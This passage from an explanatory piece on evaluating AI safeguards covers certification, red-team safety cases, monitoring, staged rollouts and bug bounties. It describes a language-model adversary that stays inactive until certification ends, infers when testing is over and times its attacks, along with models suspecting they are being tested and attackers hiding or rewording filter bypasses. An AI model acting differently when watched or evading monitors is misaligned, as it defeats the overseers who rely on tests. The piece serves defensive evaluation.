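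The argument is short. While the adversary is inactive, the system behaves exactly as it would if there were no adversary, so no test can tell the two situations apart. A test that certifies 95 percent of clean systems must also certify 95 percent of those with a hidden adversary. If nobody inspects the system afterwards or can withdraw the certificate, the expected number of extra harmful events is

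extra harm = *H* × (*v* − *c*) × probability of certification

where *H* is the number of tasks after certification, *v* is the harm rate under attack and *c* is the rate without an attack. With 1,000 tasks, rates of 30 and 2 percent, and a 95 percent chance of certification, the adversary causes 266 extra harmful events. The number of test trials doesn't appear in the formula. A longer or stricter test helps only if it certifies fewer clean systems, in which case it also keeps good products off the market.

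The test's statistical guarantee holds only for behaviour during the test. Making the test more precise doesn't extend the guarantee beyond that, and can require far more trials. In one of Singh's robot tasks, ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 23,000 trials on average, compared with a budget of 40.

Singh also tested such attacks in simulations. In a randomised experiment with an AI agent that handled banking tasks, the attacks caused 1.98 extra security violations per four tasks after certification (95 percent interval 1.67 to 2.29). In two kinds of robot task, the planning software ordered robots to move closer together than a set limit in 34 of 36 episodes after certification, although this measure doesn't show whether they would have collided.

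Keeping the certification date secret may not help. Singh gave a language model the role of the adversary and showed it clues, each right 80 percent of the time, about whether the assessment was still under way. The model's estimated probability that certification had happened was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards, and it timed its attacks accordingly.

It helps to keep monitoring the system and be ready to withdraw its permission. Live monitoring reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks when the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. Some of this reduction may have occurred because the system completed fewer tasks once the monitor had revoked its permission.

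An attacker who finds a way past a chatbot's filter before release can keep it secret until the developer has finished testing. The developer's clean result would be accurate, but the safeguards would be insufficient from the first day of deployment, because the attacker could already get harmful help.

### From red-team effort to estimated risk

The 2025 example safety case by Clymer and colleagues relies on continued testing after release to deal with changing attacks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The argument in this one is that getting past the safeguards takes novices so much time that the added risk stays below a threshold, not that the safeguards are unbreakable.

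The developer first measures the effort needed to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent a path to large-scale harm, and red-teamers try to get them answered. From these attempts, the developer estimates how long an attacker would need to get any given number of requests answered, including time lost to account bans.

The developer next estimates how many attacks novices would attempt each year, how long they would spend on each and how much harm a success would cause. The developer also needs two curves showing the chance of success after a given amount of time, one for people without the model and one for people with an unprotected version. The gap between these curves is the estimate of uplift.

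The developer then uses the red-team results to shift the second curve. Write *r* for the number of requests an attacker needs answered, *Q* for the number they would make per day with the unprotected model, and *E*(*r*) for the days spent evading safeguards. The attacker's chance of success is

*P*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *P*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days)

For example, an attacker who makes four requests a day needs 30 days to make 120 requests to the unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, the same 120 requests take 90 days.

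Finally, the developer calculates the risk in each situation:

yearly risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The average is over the different amounts of time attackers are willing to spend. For simplicity, suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each lasts 90 days.

| | Chance of success | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1% | 1 |
| Unprotected model, 90 days | 10% | 10 |
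| Protected model, 90 days (30 days' progress) | 2% | 2 |

The unprotected model adds nine successful attacks a year and the protected one adds one. The developer multiplies this by the harm per attack and checks whether the result is below the threshold. (The formula printed in the paper for the risk without a model uses the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that a protected model never adds any risk, however weak its safeguards.)

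#### The assumptions that matter most

Small errors in the uplift estimate can change the conclusion. If an attacker's chance of success after 30 days with the unprotected model is 4 percent instead of 2, the protected model adds three successful attacks a year instead of one. Existing trials can't measure differences this small. The 95 percent interval in the Active Site trial was about 17 percentage points wide.

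Only time changes an attacker's chance of success in this calculation. In reality, a model might also make possible an attack that a novice could never have carried out, however long they spent. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, although a helpful model might encourage more people to try. If attempts doubled to 200 a year, the protected model would again add three successes.

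The calculation also treats attempts as independent, which they aren't if one person finds a reliable method and posts it online. The evasion time would then fall almost to zero for everyone, and the protected model would add as many as nine successes a year. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden failure of this kind. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers need time to carry out their plans. The developer promises to correct the problem within one month, by improving the safeguards or restricting access. A month would be too long for harms that take only a few days to carry out.

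That promise is only useful if the developer notices the failure, so the safety case requires red-teaming to continue after release. The red team searches the internet for new methods, and the developer buys methods on black markets if they become cheap enough for novices. This partly answers Singh's objection to one-off certification, but the developer would still miss attackers who find their own methods and keep them private.

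Much of the remaining support for the safety case is expert judgement, for example that the test requests are representative and the estimates are cautious. It also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use, partly because models didn't seem able to deceive testers reliably at the time. That assumption looks less secure in late 2026, since Järviniemi and colleagues found that some newer models often suspect they are in a simulation. Clymer and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause a disaster, which doesn't depend on whether models can tell they are being tested.

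They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It seems useful mainly because it exposes each judgement to criticism. An outsider who doubts the conclusion can change the assumed number of attempts or the assumed time needed to evade safeguards, and see whether the risk still falls below the threshold.

### When everyone has the safeguard

Once a company gives every user the same filter, it has no control group. It can count the successful attacks it detects with the filter on, but it doesn't know how many would succeed with the filter off. The probability of necessity (PN) could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. A log of 10,000 blocked requests doesn't narrow this range much, because the model might have refused all of them without the filter.

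Output filters are a partial exception. An output filter blocks an answer after the model has written it, so the company can save the answer and have experts grade it. If 300 of 1,000 blocked answers were harmful, the filter was necessary to stop those 300 from reaching the user at that moment, unless another check would have caught them. The company learns this without exposing anyone to extra risk. It doesn't learn whether the users would have succeeded in doing harm, or whether they later got the same information by rephrasing the request.

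#### Staged rollouts

A company that introduces a filter gradually can choose at random which customers get it first and use the rest as a control group until the rollout is complete. It can then compare the rate of harmful answers in the two groups. The same judge has to grade both groups, and it should be separate from the filter, or the company will miss whatever the filter misses. This design has an advantage over red-teaming because it measures the filter's effect among actual users, including attackers.

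Attackers may not stay in their assigned group. If half of all accounts lack the filter, someone who opens five accounts has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one without it. The company should therefore randomise by verified customer or organisation instead of by account.

Testing a safeguard against rare harms also requires a lot of data. If 1 in 10,000 conversations includes a harmful answer and the filter halves that rate, the company needs about 470,000 independent conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large service could collect that many quickly, but grading them all would take substantial work.

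Companies often introduce features by country or subscription type instead of at random. They can still estimate a filter's effect by comparing how much the rate of harmful answers changes in each group. Suppose the rate falls from 8 to 3 per 100,000 conversations in the group that gets the filter, and from 9 to 7 in the group that doesn't have it yet. The first group's rate fell by 5 and the second's by 2, so the filter's estimated effect is a reduction of 3 per 100,000. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the filter. A new attack that spreads in only one country would violate that assumption.

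#### Just above and below the threshold

Many filters give each request a risk score and block it if the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, requests that score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably very similar, but the filter blocks only the second. The company can therefore compare later outcomes for the two groups of users. If 6 percent of users just below the threshold obtain harmful help within a week, compared with 2 percent of those just above it, a block reduces the chance of obtaining such help in that week by about 4 percentage points. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

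The estimate of the filter's effect applies only to borderline requests, not to a blatant request that scores 0.99 or a well-disguised one that scores 0.10.

Attackers can also spoil the comparison by rewording a blocked request until it gets through. The requests just below the threshold would then include many from the most determined attackers, and blocking would look more effective than it is. An unusually large number of requests just below the threshold would be a warning sign. Using only each customer's first suspicious request would reduce the problem, provided the customer hadn't practised on another account. The company should also check whether crossing the threshold has other consequences. If each block counts towards an account ban, for example, the comparison measures the combined effect of the block and the risk of a ban.

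#### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding ways past a safeguard. It can show that the safeguard is insufficient and reveal weaknesses that the company's own testers missed, but it doesn't give a success rate unless the company knows how many people tried and for how long. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguard may be strong, the reward may be too small to attract skilled people, or someone may have found a weakness and expect to gain more by not reporting it.

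Companies could learn more from bounty hunters finding nothing if they also tested the hunters. They could plant ten known weaknesses in a copy of the system that can't give dangerous help, and see how many the hunters find. If the hunters find nine, their failure to find anything in the real system is fairly good evidence that it is safe. This test would measure the first of Kaur's two rates, how often a procedure succeeds on an unsafe system.

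Two groups searching separately can also help estimate how many weaknesses remain. If one group finds 20 and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, which leaves about five. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations in the same way, by catching animals in two rounds and counting how many were caught both times. The method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice some are easier, and both groups will probably find those, so the true number remaining is likely to be higher than the estimate.

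To estimate the effect of a particular filter, the company would still need a comparison. It could randomly assign bounty hunters to versions of the system with and without the filter.

#### The limit on withholding protection

Only the company that runs the service can use most of these designs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that if a product team distrusts a benchmark, it can run a pilot, watch the data and then decide. Regulators mostly have to act after the event or demand public, standardised evidence in advance. Otherwise they need ways to keep deployment controlled and reversible, such as requiring a staged rollout and access to its results.

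Even a company can't ethically run every comparison. Medical researchers generally randomise patients only if they are unsure which treatment is better and the patients agree to take part. When a company withholds a filter, the people at risk include some who may never have heard of the company and can't consent.

For the worst harms, a company would probably learn nothing from a trial that withholds protection. Suppose one customer in a million would carry out a serious attack that the company's filter would prevent. If the company leaves 500,000 customers without the filter, the chance of at least one such attack is 39 percent. The company would be taking that risk for an experiment in which there would most likely be no attacks in either group.

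The objection is weaker if the harm is minor, such as unwanted advertising, or if the company can't give everyone the filter at once. In the second case, choosing the first customers at random may leave nobody worse off than any other order would. Customers still waiting for the filter are unprotected, though, so the company should stop the comparison early if the filter clearly works. A company can also compare a new filter with the current one rather than with no filter, or test whether a redundant layer is worth keeping while the other layers stay on. For catastrophic harms, it should test the unprotected system outside the public service, with vetted red-teamers working on harmless stand-in tasks.
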